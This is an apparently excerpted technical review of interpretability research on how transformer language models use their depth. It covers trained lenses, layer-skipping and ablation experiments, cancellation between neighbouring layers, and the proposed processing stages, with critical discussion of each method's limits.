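Each lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a lens trained on the true next token could learn things about language that the model never learned. Their lenses predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family they tested, and were much less biased towards particular tokens. A lens trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, as expected if the directions change gradually from layer to layer.

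### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) made the most detailed recent use of trained lenses to divide a model into depth bands, in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from two openly released families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. They trained the lenses on 226 million tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of text. More than half of the tokens came from a general web crawl, and the rest came from a second web collection, scientific papers, computer code, a question-and-answer site and Wikipedia. They took their measurements on about 16 million held-out tokens from the same six sources.

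Lombardo and colleagues look for phases in the lenses themselves. They write the correction as (I + A)h + b, where I leaves the vector h unchanged, so A contains only what the lens changes. A standard decomposition of A ranks the directions in the stream by how strongly the lens acts on them. For each layer, they take the top few per cent of directions and measure how closely these line up with the next layer's, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. This similarity rises over the early layers, stays roughly level and then falls towards the end of the model.

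To find the boundaries, they smooth the similarity curve and split it at the middle layer. In each half, they draw a straight line between the curve's two ends and put a boundary at the layer where the curve is farthest from the line. They repeat this with the top 5%, 10% and 15% of directions and use the most common boundary, or the median if all three differ.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Final token ranked first by trained lens | Final token ranked first by logit lens | Size of feed-forward and attention updates |
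|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8% | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | About 1% | Qwen2.5: feed-forward 2.4 to 3.2 times larger; OLMo2: more balanced |
| Middle | 59.0% | Rises to about 56% | 3 to 10% | More balanced in both families |
| Last | 21.2% | Still rising | 30 to 50% | Feed-forward larger in both families |

The "final token" here is the one the model ranks first at its output. The 20% figure for the first layer comes from the paper's summary and its plots of the two 32-billion-parameter models, but its discussion of all eight models gives 28 to 33%. At either rate, a trained lens can often identify the final token after a single layer, while the logit lens almost never can. Anyone relying on the logit lens would therefore credit the last fifth of these models with a good deal that a linear map can already extract from earlier layers.

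The last column compares attention and feed-forward sublayers directly, but only by the length of the vectors they add. In the early layers of Qwen2.5, attention adds much shorter vectors than the feed-forward sublayers. The gap narrows in the middle layers and widens again near the top. The paper gives a numerical range only for the first phase of Qwen2.5 and describes the other ratios in words. A long vector can also have little effect on the prediction if it points in a direction that neither the later layers nor the unembedding uses.

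I would put little weight on the average shares of depth. The method always returns two boundaries, one in each half of the model. On a symmetrical parabola, which has no phases, it would put them at 25% and 75% of the depth, and the averages here are about 20% and 79%. The shares also vary between models, with standard deviations of 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 percentage points. A smooth arch would also pass both of Lombardo and colleagues' checks, which show that curves with a single peak fit the data well and that the boundaries barely move when the number of directions changes.

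The comparison between shallower and deeper models is better evidence. The three phases don't grow in proportion, as they would if every model had the same arch stretched over more layers. For every ten layers added in Qwen2.5, the middle phase gains about nine, the first gains one and the last gains none. In OLMo2, the middle phase gains about six, the first two to three and the last about one. These slopes come from only a handful of models per family, though the points lie close to a straight line.

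Other measurements change with depth in ways that fit the three phases. The number of independent directions the stream uses grows through the first phase, peaks near its end and then stays fairly steady. In the last phase, the layers' updates become up to ten times larger and, in seven of the eight models, use fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first layers add several candidate tokens to the stream, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the last layers write that token in a form the unembedding can decode. They acknowledge that this interpretation rests on correlations, since they did not intervene on the models.

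### Which early guesses survive

After the first layer, the top-ranked token differs from the model's final prediction at about 80% of positions. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied these early predictions in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied trained lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, then sorted the top-ranked token at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia.

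Most early guesses are very common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of guesses are among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers change about 80% of first-layer guesses, including nearly all of those outside the hundred most frequent tokens. The rates are similar in Llama 3 8B. In all the models, guesses from later layers are less likely to be changed.

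Gupta and colleagues attribute the common tokens to the lack of context in early layers, because the best guess without any information about the text is the most frequent token. But the early readings must also contain something about the text, most likely the identity of the current token, since about a fifth of the common-token guesses are right. "The" makes up only 4 to 5% of the corpus, so a lens that always answered "the" would probably match the model's final choice much less often.

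How early the final prediction appears depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reach it closer to layer 20. Answers to factual questions also appear late, even though Gupta and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly. A one-token answer first reaches the top rank at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25 in both. The later tokens of a long answer reach it at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, such as "New York City", the averages for the first, second and third tokens are layers 27, 20 and 12.

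These results support the suggestion in the previous section that the choice of text explains much of the early rise in Yu and colleagues' average, since random sentences contain many determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks.

It's less clear that the model finishes computing these tokens early. Suppose the lens shows "the" at layer 1 for nearly every prompt. Whenever the final prediction is also "the", we would record that the model had reached its answer at layer 1, even if "the" was only a default guess at that point. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which a token entered the top rank, and got a similar ordering. But a default guess that later layers don't replace would count as early on that measure too.

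### When the lens supplies the prediction

A more basic objection is that the lens may be making the predictions rather than the model. Suppose a direction in the residual stream records only that the current token is "because". A trained lens can learn to map this direction to a high logit for "of", since "of" often follows "because" and the model often predicts it. The lens would then show "of" at layer 1 even if the model didn't compute that prediction until layer 10. Training rewards this as much as it rewards translating a prediction the model has already made.

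The early guesses of common tokens could arise in a similar way. If the stream contained no useful information, the lens could do no better than give the same distribution every time. The distribution with the lowest average divergence is the average of the model's final distributions, and its top-ranked token would be a very common one. When the stream contains little useful information, guessing common tokens may therefore minimize the lens's average divergence, whatever the model is doing.

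Gupta and colleagues ran two tests for bias in the lens. In one, they compared the average probability the lens gave each token with the average at the model's output, and found a close match. This is weak evidence, because the uninformative lens just described would match those averages exactly. In the other, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers, so its frequency in the training loss alone probably didn't produce the result, at least for that token. The retraining didn't test whether the lens was turning the current token into a likely successor.

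Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested this possibility more directly. A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it. They skipped every layer of the transformer and fitted a linear map from the input embeddings to the unembedding's input space. The resulting log probabilities had a correlation with those of a bigram model of 0.936 for Pythia 1B and 0.921 for a retrained GPT-2 small, but only 0.615 for Pythia 160M. Without the fitted map, the embeddings and unembedding alone gave correlations of 0.628, 0.680 and 0.305, respectively.

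So a linear map can supply good word-pair predictions before any layer has run. Chang and Bergen fitted this map to imitate bigram predictions, whereas a normal trained lens is fitted to imitate the full model. Their experiment therefore shows that a lens could make word-pair predictions from the embeddings, but not how much of a normal lens's early accuracy comes from doing so. An ordinary lens trained on the embeddings would be a useful baseline. If it also ranked the final token first at 20% of positions, we could learn nothing from the reading after layer 1 about what that layer had added.

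There is some evidence that the first layer brings the stream closer to the form used at the output, which leaves less of the conversion to the lens. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from the stream at each depth to the final stream and measured how much each map rotated the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the typical rotation fell from 70.5 degrees at the embedding to 46.3 degrees after the first layer.

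They also searched for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions when all other weights, except the embeddings and normalisation, were set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with a bigram model. Feed-forward sublayers contained 82% of these weights, and the first feed-forward sublayer contained more than any other sublayer. Finding such a set is not very surprising in itself, because the search also succeeded with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else.

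Removing the set from the trained model is a stronger test. This did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger set that Chang and Bergen had selected to preserve the model's full predictions, and the damaged model repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the sublayers in the same way, had almost no effect. Ordinary prediction therefore depends on these weights, many of which are at the bottom of the model. But they may do more than produce bigram predictions, since every later layer builds on the first layer's output. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes bigram predictions as an intermediate step.

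### Do later layers use what the lens reads?

Even if a prediction is already in the residual stream, later layers may not use it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that information decoded by any lens doesn't necessarily cause the output.

Belrose and colleagues checked this by finding the directions in the stream whose removal most changed the trained lens's prediction. They then removed the same directions from the model and let the later layers recompute. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, about three-quarters of the way up, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but almost none on the model.

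In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the model also changed in the same way. They took the part of the stream that most influenced the lens, replaced it with values from another text, and compared the shift in the lens's distribution with the shift in the model's output. The shifts agreed better at higher layers, and somewhat better for the trained lens than for the logit lens. The support is therefore weakest in the early layers, where the objection about word pairs is most serious.

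Gupta and colleagues tested the lens on questions with a fixed set of answers. On multiple-choice questions, the lens shows the valid letters A, B, C and D gathering at the top ranks in the first half of the model, while the choice between them continues in later layers. To test whether the choice really continues there, they took the stream at the answer position from a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied the stream in the lower layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in the upper layers.

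The lens predicted where this switch would happen in three of the four models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an allowed answer, ranked highly in the middle layers. The experiment shows, without relying on the lens, that the choice of possible answers is fixed in the stream by the upper layers. It doesn't test whether anything later uses an early reading of "the".

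Some middle-layer readings are more accurate than the model's final prediction, which is hard to explain if the lens is only supplying common word pairs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Lenses trained only to match the model's output came closer to the true probabilities at early and middle layers than the output did. When Belrose and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels, the lens's accuracy on the task peaked at an early layer in three models, then fell to chance by the output. In both cases, the lower layers had extracted useful information that the final prediction did not reflect.

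A layer can also contribute to the prediction when the lens can't read it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when researchers add them to the stream. A learned correction to the lens did little to make these vectors readable. At best, in a Mistral model, it raised the share of top-ten tokens related to the right answer from 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper treats this as a strong negative result because its lens could rescale coordinates but not rotate them. I think that restriction makes the result weaker, since a full trained lens might succeed. Still, the vectors change what the model does even though the lens, with or without the correction, can't turn them into the answer.

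## What each sublayer writes, and which later layers and tokens use it

Lenses decode the residual stream through the unembedding. Csordás and colleagues instead measured the vector that each sublayer adds to the stream, then removed it to see what changed in later layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and wanted to know whether deep layers build on earlier layers' results or only make small adjustments to an existing prediction.

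Most of their measurements come from 10 random problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that disturbing a model's layers lowers its performance most on this kind of task.

### The size and direction of a write

Call the vector that a sublayer adds its write. Its relative size is its length divided by the length of the stream it joins:

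relative size of an attention write = ‖a‖ / ‖h‖

relative size of a feed-forward write = ‖m‖ / ‖h′‖

Its direction relative to the stream is the cosine of the angle between them, which for attention is

cos(a, h) = a·h / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)

and for a feed-forward sublayer is the same formula with m and h′. A positive cosine means that the write strengthens what the stream already contains, and a negative cosine means that it partly erases it. At zero, the write is perpendicular to the stream, which suggests new information. This interpretation is only approximate, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. One write can erase an old feature and add a new one, and the cosine would then show only the erasing. Models may also store many features along overlapping directions, so that strengthening one slightly changes others.

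Neither measure shows what a write does to the prediction. Suppose the stream has only two entries and starts at (10, 0). The first entry has no effect on the logits, and the second is the lead of "Paris" over "London", with the normalising factor s fixed at 1. Three sublayers then write in turn:

| Write | Stream afterwards | Relative size | Cosine with the stream | Change in the lead of "Paris" |
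|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | (16, 0) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| (−5, 0) | (11, 0) | 0.31 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (11, 2) | 0.18 | 0 | +2 |

The first two writes are the largest, but they add up to only (1, 0), which has no direct effect on the choice. The third write is the smallest, but it raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.88. The first write could still affect the choice indirectly if a sublayer used the first entry before the second write removed most of it.

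In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each sublayer's write relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model. It drops sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of the decline occurs because the residual stream's norm grows with depth.

The cosine changes at the same place, turning from mostly negative to positive around the middle. It is close to zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that the layer mainly brings in information from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a stretch and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. So layers in the lower half make large writes that often erase part of the stream, while those in the upper half make smaller writes that mostly reinforce it.

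### Skipping one layer at a time

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt through the model and recorded the stream at every layer. They then ran the same prompt again but skipped one layer, so that the stream entered the next layer exactly as it had entered the skipped one. All the layers above recomputed their outputs from this altered stream. Write c for a later layer's combined write (a + m) in the first run and c̄ for the same layer's write in the second. The effect of the skip on that layer is

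‖c − c̄‖ / ‖c‖

A value of 0 means that the later layer wrote the same vector as before. A value of 1 means that the change was as long as the original vector, which happens, for example, if the layer now writes nothing, or if it writes a vector of the same length turned by 60 degrees. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value across all token positions and prompts. They reasoned that the model might need some deep layers only for rare, unusually deep computations, which an average would hide.

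They also measured how much the skip changed the model's output, using the straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities with and without the skip. If "Paris" falls from 0.993 to 0.731 and "London" rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.37. They again kept the maximum.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers wrote, much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as the others for the output probabilities. So the lower layers have large indirect effects, while the upper layers act mostly through their direct effects. Each upper layer adjusts the logits itself, and the layers above it write much the same thing even when it is skipped.

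These results are maxima over all positions. If even the largest change is small, the upper layers depend little on each other on these 10 problems. A large maximum for the output is weaker evidence, because one position is enough to produce it. For example, removing 1 logit from the lead of "Paris" moves the probabilities by a distance of 0.33 if the lead was 1, but by only 0.04 if it was 4. Over a thousand or so positions, two tokens will usually be nearly tied somewhere. The test therefore shows that each upper layer matters a great deal at some position, but not how much it matters on a typical token.

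The small writes of upper layers partly explain why these layers depend only weakly on each other. If a write is only 5% as long as the stream, removing it changes the next sublayer's input by about 5%, and most sublayers will give nearly the same output. A sublayer could still respond strongly to a small change in a particular direction, so the skipping test provides information that write size doesn't, but the two results should tend to agree.

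### Effects on later tokens

A layer can also affect predictions at later positions through attention. To isolate this effect, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position, skipped a layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured changes only at the positions after it.

Layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on what layers wrote at later tokens. Skipping second-half layers also changed the predictions at later tokens much less than skipping first-half layers did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the prediction at the current position rather than computing intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

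Some decline towards the top is inevitable, because what a layer writes at "France" can reach "is" only through attention in a higher layer, and the last layer has no layer above it. But this can't explain a sharp drop near the middle, where about 40 layers of attention remain above. When a model generates text, the upper layers also affect later tokens by helping to choose each token, which the model then takes as input. The experiment excludes this route by using a fixed text, so it measures only what passes between positions inside the model.

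Csordás and colleagues supported their interpretation with a logit lens. From about the middle of the model on, its readings were much closer to the final prediction. This part of the evidence is weaker, because a logit lens can miss predictions that the residual stream already contains in another form.

Csordás and colleagues also tested which layers directly use the writes of earlier layers. They subtracted one layer's write from the input of a later layer, without letting the change affect the layers between them. On later tokens, most pairs of layers interacted little, but a few interacted strongly, including some pairs that were far apart. The researchers compare these pairs to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. So although the lower half of the layers builds and the upper half refines on average,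 specific mechanisms may still connect distant layers.

### Harder problems and other models

If a model solved a problem by combining partial results, each step would have to happen in a higher layer than the one before, and longer problems should need more of the depth. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. If e_l is the importance of layer l, as measured by its effect on later tokens, the score is

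d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

This score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and equally so, the score would be 15. If layer 20 mattered three times as much as layer 10, it would be 17.5.

Harder problems showed no sign of shifting computation to deeper layers. The score was computed on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, sorted by difficulty, and on questions from MQuAKE, sorted by how many facts the model has to chain together, with 20 examples at each level.

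In another test, they replaced one token's residual stream at one layer with an average vector, to find how deep into the model the answer still depended on that token. For arithmetic in the Llama models, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer, and tokens from later steps of the calculation were not needed any longer than the rest. The pattern was less clear for questions that chain two facts together, though erasing a token in the second half of the model again had little effect.

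These tests can miss later work at the final position. Suppose the problem is (3 + 4) × 5, and attention copies the 5 to the final position in layer 20. Erasing the 5 at its original position in layer 30 would then change nothing, even if the model didn't multiply until layer 35. The erasure test shows when the model last uses a token's own stream, which can be well before it finishes using the information. The depth score has the same limitation because it counts only effects on later tokens. The first skipping test covers work at the final position and showed weak dependence between upper layers there too, but Csordás and colleagues didn't use it to compare easy problems with hard ones.

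They also asked whether deeper models do anything that shallower ones don't. They fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model may therefore spread a similar computation over more layers, though they compared only one pair of models. Extra depth does seem to help, because across 132 openly available base models, depth predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for the width of the stream and of the feed-forward sublayers.

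The drop in the second half also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The instruction-tuned 70B model shows it too, although each layer affects later predictions somewhat more. The drop is less pronounced in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, where the relative size of the upper layers' writes stays steadier.

In Qwen 3 32B, the upper layers also have less effect on later tokens, but the model makes substantial writes throughout its depth, and the early ones are less important than the late ones. Its lower layers seem to collect information without building on what earlier layers wrote at earlier tokens. The model starts to combine information across tokens at about layer 40 of 64, when nearly everything from the layers below becomes important. A single layer does much of this combining. A division at the middle is therefore not a general property of transformers, or even of the Qwen 3 family.

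Experiments on smaller models trained from scratch suggest that training affects how much depth a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million parameters on arithmetic, and all of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was greater when the models learned to predict only the answers and not the questions. Predicting only the answers also raised accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT, a design that reuses the same weights at several depths. Training an existing Llama model further on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. The comparison of depth relies on four examples inspected by hand, so it is only suggestive.

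Later papers have reused the method. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies it to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and lists better-validated measures of effective depth as future work. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies it to protein models, which process sequences of amino acids. Skipping early layers usually changed later layers the most, and in a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping much of the second half had little effect on the layers after it. ESM3 was a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also tended to have small effects. The models that don't generate their sequences in order had a second group of low-effect layers near the input.

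### Replacing the states of earlier tokens

Skipping one layer at a time can underestimate a group of layers, because the others may make up for the missing one. An earlier study avoided this problem by altering all the upper layers together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, left the current token alone and changed the streams of every token before it, from a chosen layer upwards. They did this in several ways:

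- In the freezing test, all layers above layer k received the earlier tokens' streams as they stood at layer k. This is equivalent to skipping every higher layer at those positions.
- In the noise test, they replaced the earlier tokens' streams at layer k with vectors of the same length, either random or made by shuffling the original entries, and let the model continue from there.
- In the attention test, they skipped the attention sublayer in every layer from k upwards, so that no further information could pass between tokens.

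Freezing tests whether the model needs to process the earlier tokens any further. Noise tests whether it still needs their content at all. If the model still predicts well with noise, its upper layers can't have needed much from those tokens. If it predicts badly, the result is harder to interpret, because the random vectors may themselves cause errors.

They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which all have 32 layers, on three tasks: naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering questions about a paragraph from SQuAD, and summarising news articles. For sums with single digits they used Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, because the other models did very poorly on them. The table gives the point from which each change caused little or no loss compared with the unaltered model.

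| Task | Freezing | Noise | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | About layer 15 | About layers 20 to 25 | About layers 20 to 25 |
| Sums | Layer 16 | Top 10% of layers only | Never: accuracy fell to chance |
| SQuAD questions | Llama2 about 20, Yi 25, Mistral 30 | Llama2 25 to 27; the others never fully | Llama2 27; the others never fully |
| Summaries | Llama2 about 20, Yi near the top; Mistral slightly worse throughout | Yi near the top; clear loss in the others | Similar to noise |

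Changes in lower layers reduced accuracy far more, often to chance. On capitals, accuracy usually recovered abruptly once the change began above a certain layer, which ranged from layer 8 for freezing in Llama2 to layer 25 for shuffled vectors in Yi.

For capitals and sums, the freezing results agree closely with those of Csordás and colleagues. Answers were about as accurate as before when the top half of the model stopped processing the earlier tokens. In the noise experiments, the model needed those tokens' content up to a somewhat higher layer. Between the middle of the model and that layer, attention seems to use information about earlier tokens that the lower layers have already finished preparing.

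Sums are the main exception. Llemma tolerated noise in layers near the top, but dropping the attention sublayers from any layer upward reduced it to chance. Part of this damage may come from attention no longer using the position's own stream, which the noise test leaves intact. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest instead that the model has to keep using attention up to the top layer because every token in a sum is critical.

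They also replaced the stream at "Italy" in the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" with the stream at "France" from the same layer of another prompt. The swap changed the answer to "Paris" in the lower layers, but in roughly the top third, the model still answered "Rome". By then, the final position no longer needed the country's name from its original position.

Most of these tests score only whether the answer is right. A model could become much less confident in "Rome" and still be scored as correct, so the results don't rule out a contribution to the token's log probability. The results also vary considerably by task. For capitals, Mistral could do without further processing from the middle of the model onward, but it needed nearly all of its layers for SQuAD, where it has to find the answer in a paragraph.

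The upper layers' states also seem more useful for tokens that the model generates than for those in its prompt. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) describes a way to save memory by giving the upper layers no access to the prompt's tokens, while still letting generated tokens attend to one another at every depth. Removing this access as well, so that each generated token's upper layers could attend only to itself and a marker at the start of the text, lowered the average score from 51.2 to 47.2, with losses in every category. The upper layers can therefore work with little information from a long prompt, but they still need information about the most recent part of the answer.

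### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the writes of different layers with one another, rather than with the whole stream as in the measurements above. For every pair of layers, it takes the cosine between one layer's combined write and the other's at the same token, and averages it over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

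In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. The average cosine was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart wrote in directions that were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the opposition between neighbours. Much of the work on direct contributions to the logits used GPT-2, so its results may not carry over fully to newer models.

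A cosine of −0.2 means modest cancellation. If both writes have length 1, the second removes a fifth of the first along its own direction. If the second is twice as long, it removes two-fifths. Still, the value is far from what chance would give, since cosines between random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, typically vary by only about 0.016 around zero. Real writes aren't random, because each layer uses some directions more than others, so Patrawala and colleagues also drew the two writes independently from each layer's actual outputs. A typical case of cancellation was still about three standard deviations from the average under this stricter comparison.

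The cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then became stronger and more widespread. It also varies with the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many of the 31 neighbouring pairs in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine below −0.1. The count averaged 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". It tended to be high for numbers, dates and punctuation, and rose by about one for every extra 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The researchers suggest that cancellation is more common where a token's meaning depends on its context.

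Attention writes from different layers tend to point in similar directions, so they mostly reinforce one another. Feed-forward writes tend to oppose both the previous layer's feed-forward write and the attention write just before them, so the feed-forward sublayers seem to do most of the cancelling. Attention may still help determine what they cancel, since the amount of preceding text could hardly affect the cancelling without it.

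To test whether one layer responds to the one below, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the lower layer's write before the next layer received it. As they made it larger, the next layer's write opposed it more strongly, and this opposition grew nearly linearly. When they removed the lower layer's write, the next layer's write often pointed in the same direction as the missing one and partly replaced it. This resembles self-repair, but removing a whole write also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

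This makes the skipping experiments harder to interpret. When skipping a layer greatly changes what the next layer writes, some of the change may occur because the next layer was building on the skipped layer's result, and some because it no longer has anything to cancel. The large dependence between layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B could therefore be a mixture of building and erasing, and we can't tell how much of each there is from the size of the change alone.

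The cancellation is selective. If a layer's input changes by a small amount Δ, its write changes by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix of the layer's sensitivities at that input. If JΔ = −Δ, the layer removes the change completely. If JΔ = 0.5Δ, it makes the change 50% larger. Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrised version of J to split the previous layer's write into separate directions, and examined the 50 that carried the most of it. In most other pairs of layers the values for these directions were close to 0, but in pairs with cancellation they fell into two groups, near −1 and near 0.5. The next layer in those pairs therefore removes some parts of the write almost entirely and strengthens others, though the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the write's variance.

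Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. They did not test this explanation directly. They also considered a simpler one: normalisation removes information about the stream's length from each sublayer's input, so a sublayer may write too much and the next layer may then remove the excess. If so, the reduction should be more uniform than they found. The cancellation also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently.

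Because writes can cancel each other, the size of a write can exaggerate its contribution to the final sum. A sublayer's log-probability score could also exaggerate its contribution, if one layer raises the probability of "Paris" and the next lowers it again. Adding the two layers' writes before measuring them would better show what remains, but it would hide anything the second layer used before erasing it.

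### Opposite effects on effective rank

Attention and feed-forward sublayers also differ in how they change the variety of vectors across a prompt. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, took the stream at every position of a multiple-choice prompt, subtracted the average vector, and calculated how the positions vary together. This variation splits into independent directions, each with a share p of the total. The effective rank is

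exp(−Σ p log p)

The effective rank is 5 if the variation spreads evenly over five directions, but 1.38 if one direction has 90% of it and another has 10%. In 14 models from four families, the effective rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose again.

At that minimum, attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), while the feed-forward sublayer lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The 480 measurements cover Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and the signs were the same in all six combinations of model and question set. The increase from attention may seem surprising, because averaging information from many positions could make their vectors more alike.

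It's not clear what the feed-forward reduction means for the prediction. A sublayer could lower the effective rank by compressing information from the whole prompt, as Eliasof's account of the minimum suggests. It could also lower it by writing one very long vector at a single position, because that position would then account for most of the variation. The measurements also apply to only one point in each model, often well before the answer becomes readable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the layers, while intermediate readings of the answer were most accurate at about 74%.

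## Removing whole layers, attention sublayers or feed-forward sublayers

The size of a sublayer's output is a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on it, because the next layer may cancel most of a large output, and a small output may change which of two tokens the model predicts. Removing the sublayer tests this dependence directly. Researchers have removed single sublayers, single layers and up to half of a model's layers at once, then measured how much worse the model performed.

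### Zero ablation, mean ablation and skipping

Zero ablation replaces a sublayer's output with zeros. For an attention sublayer, h′ = h + a becomes h′ = h, which is the same as skipping the sublayer. Skipping a whole layer sets both a and the feed-forward output m to zero, so the next layer receives the skipped layer's input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, ā, giving h′ = h + ā.

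Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different scores, because a sublayer's average output usually isn't zero and later layers may rely on it. Suppose a sublayer writes 11 along some direction when the text is about France and 9 when it isn't, and both kinds of text are equally common. A later sublayer works properly only if this number is close to 10. Mean ablation sets the number to 10, so the model loses the information about France and little else. Zero ablation sets it to 0, so the later sublayer gets an input unlike any it had in training. Zero ablation would therefore make the first sublayer look vital to every prediction, even though a constant could replace most of what it contributes.

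A drawback of mean ablation is that the average may be a value that later layers never normally receive, such as 10 when a sublayer writes either 0 or 20. Studies that remove many layers nearly always use zero ablation or skipping, so their scores include any damage from losing the constant part of the output.

### Deleting or swapping one layer

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers. In a second test, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measured the divergence from the original output and the share of positions where the top-ranked token stayed the same.

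Deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Changing the last layers also tended to do a lot of damage, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions when the last two layers were swapped. Changing the middle layers did far less damage. Overall, Lad and colleagues report that the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining, though this range clearly excludes the first layer.

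Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' outputs in the final sum, although each layer computes its output from a slightly different input. If the two layers worked independently, swapping them would change nothing, while deleting one would still remove its contribution. The result therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers don't depend much on their exact order, and that deleting one does damage partly because its contribution is useful.

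Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the embedding, because it converts the token's vector into the form that all the other layers use. They describe it as a function of the current token only. That seems too strong, since the first layer has an attention sublayer, and Csordás and colleagues interpreted what it adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B as mainly information from neighbouring tokens. On either account, every later layer was trained on a residual stream that the first layer had already changed.

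### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages, based on these tests and other measurements, some of which also covered the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins word fragments into words and names | Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
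| Feature engineering | Works out what words mean in context | Simple classifiers detect a word's sense best from the middle layers, while the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise particular tokens appear from about the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower particular tokens become more common than those that raise them, and feed-forward writes grow longer |

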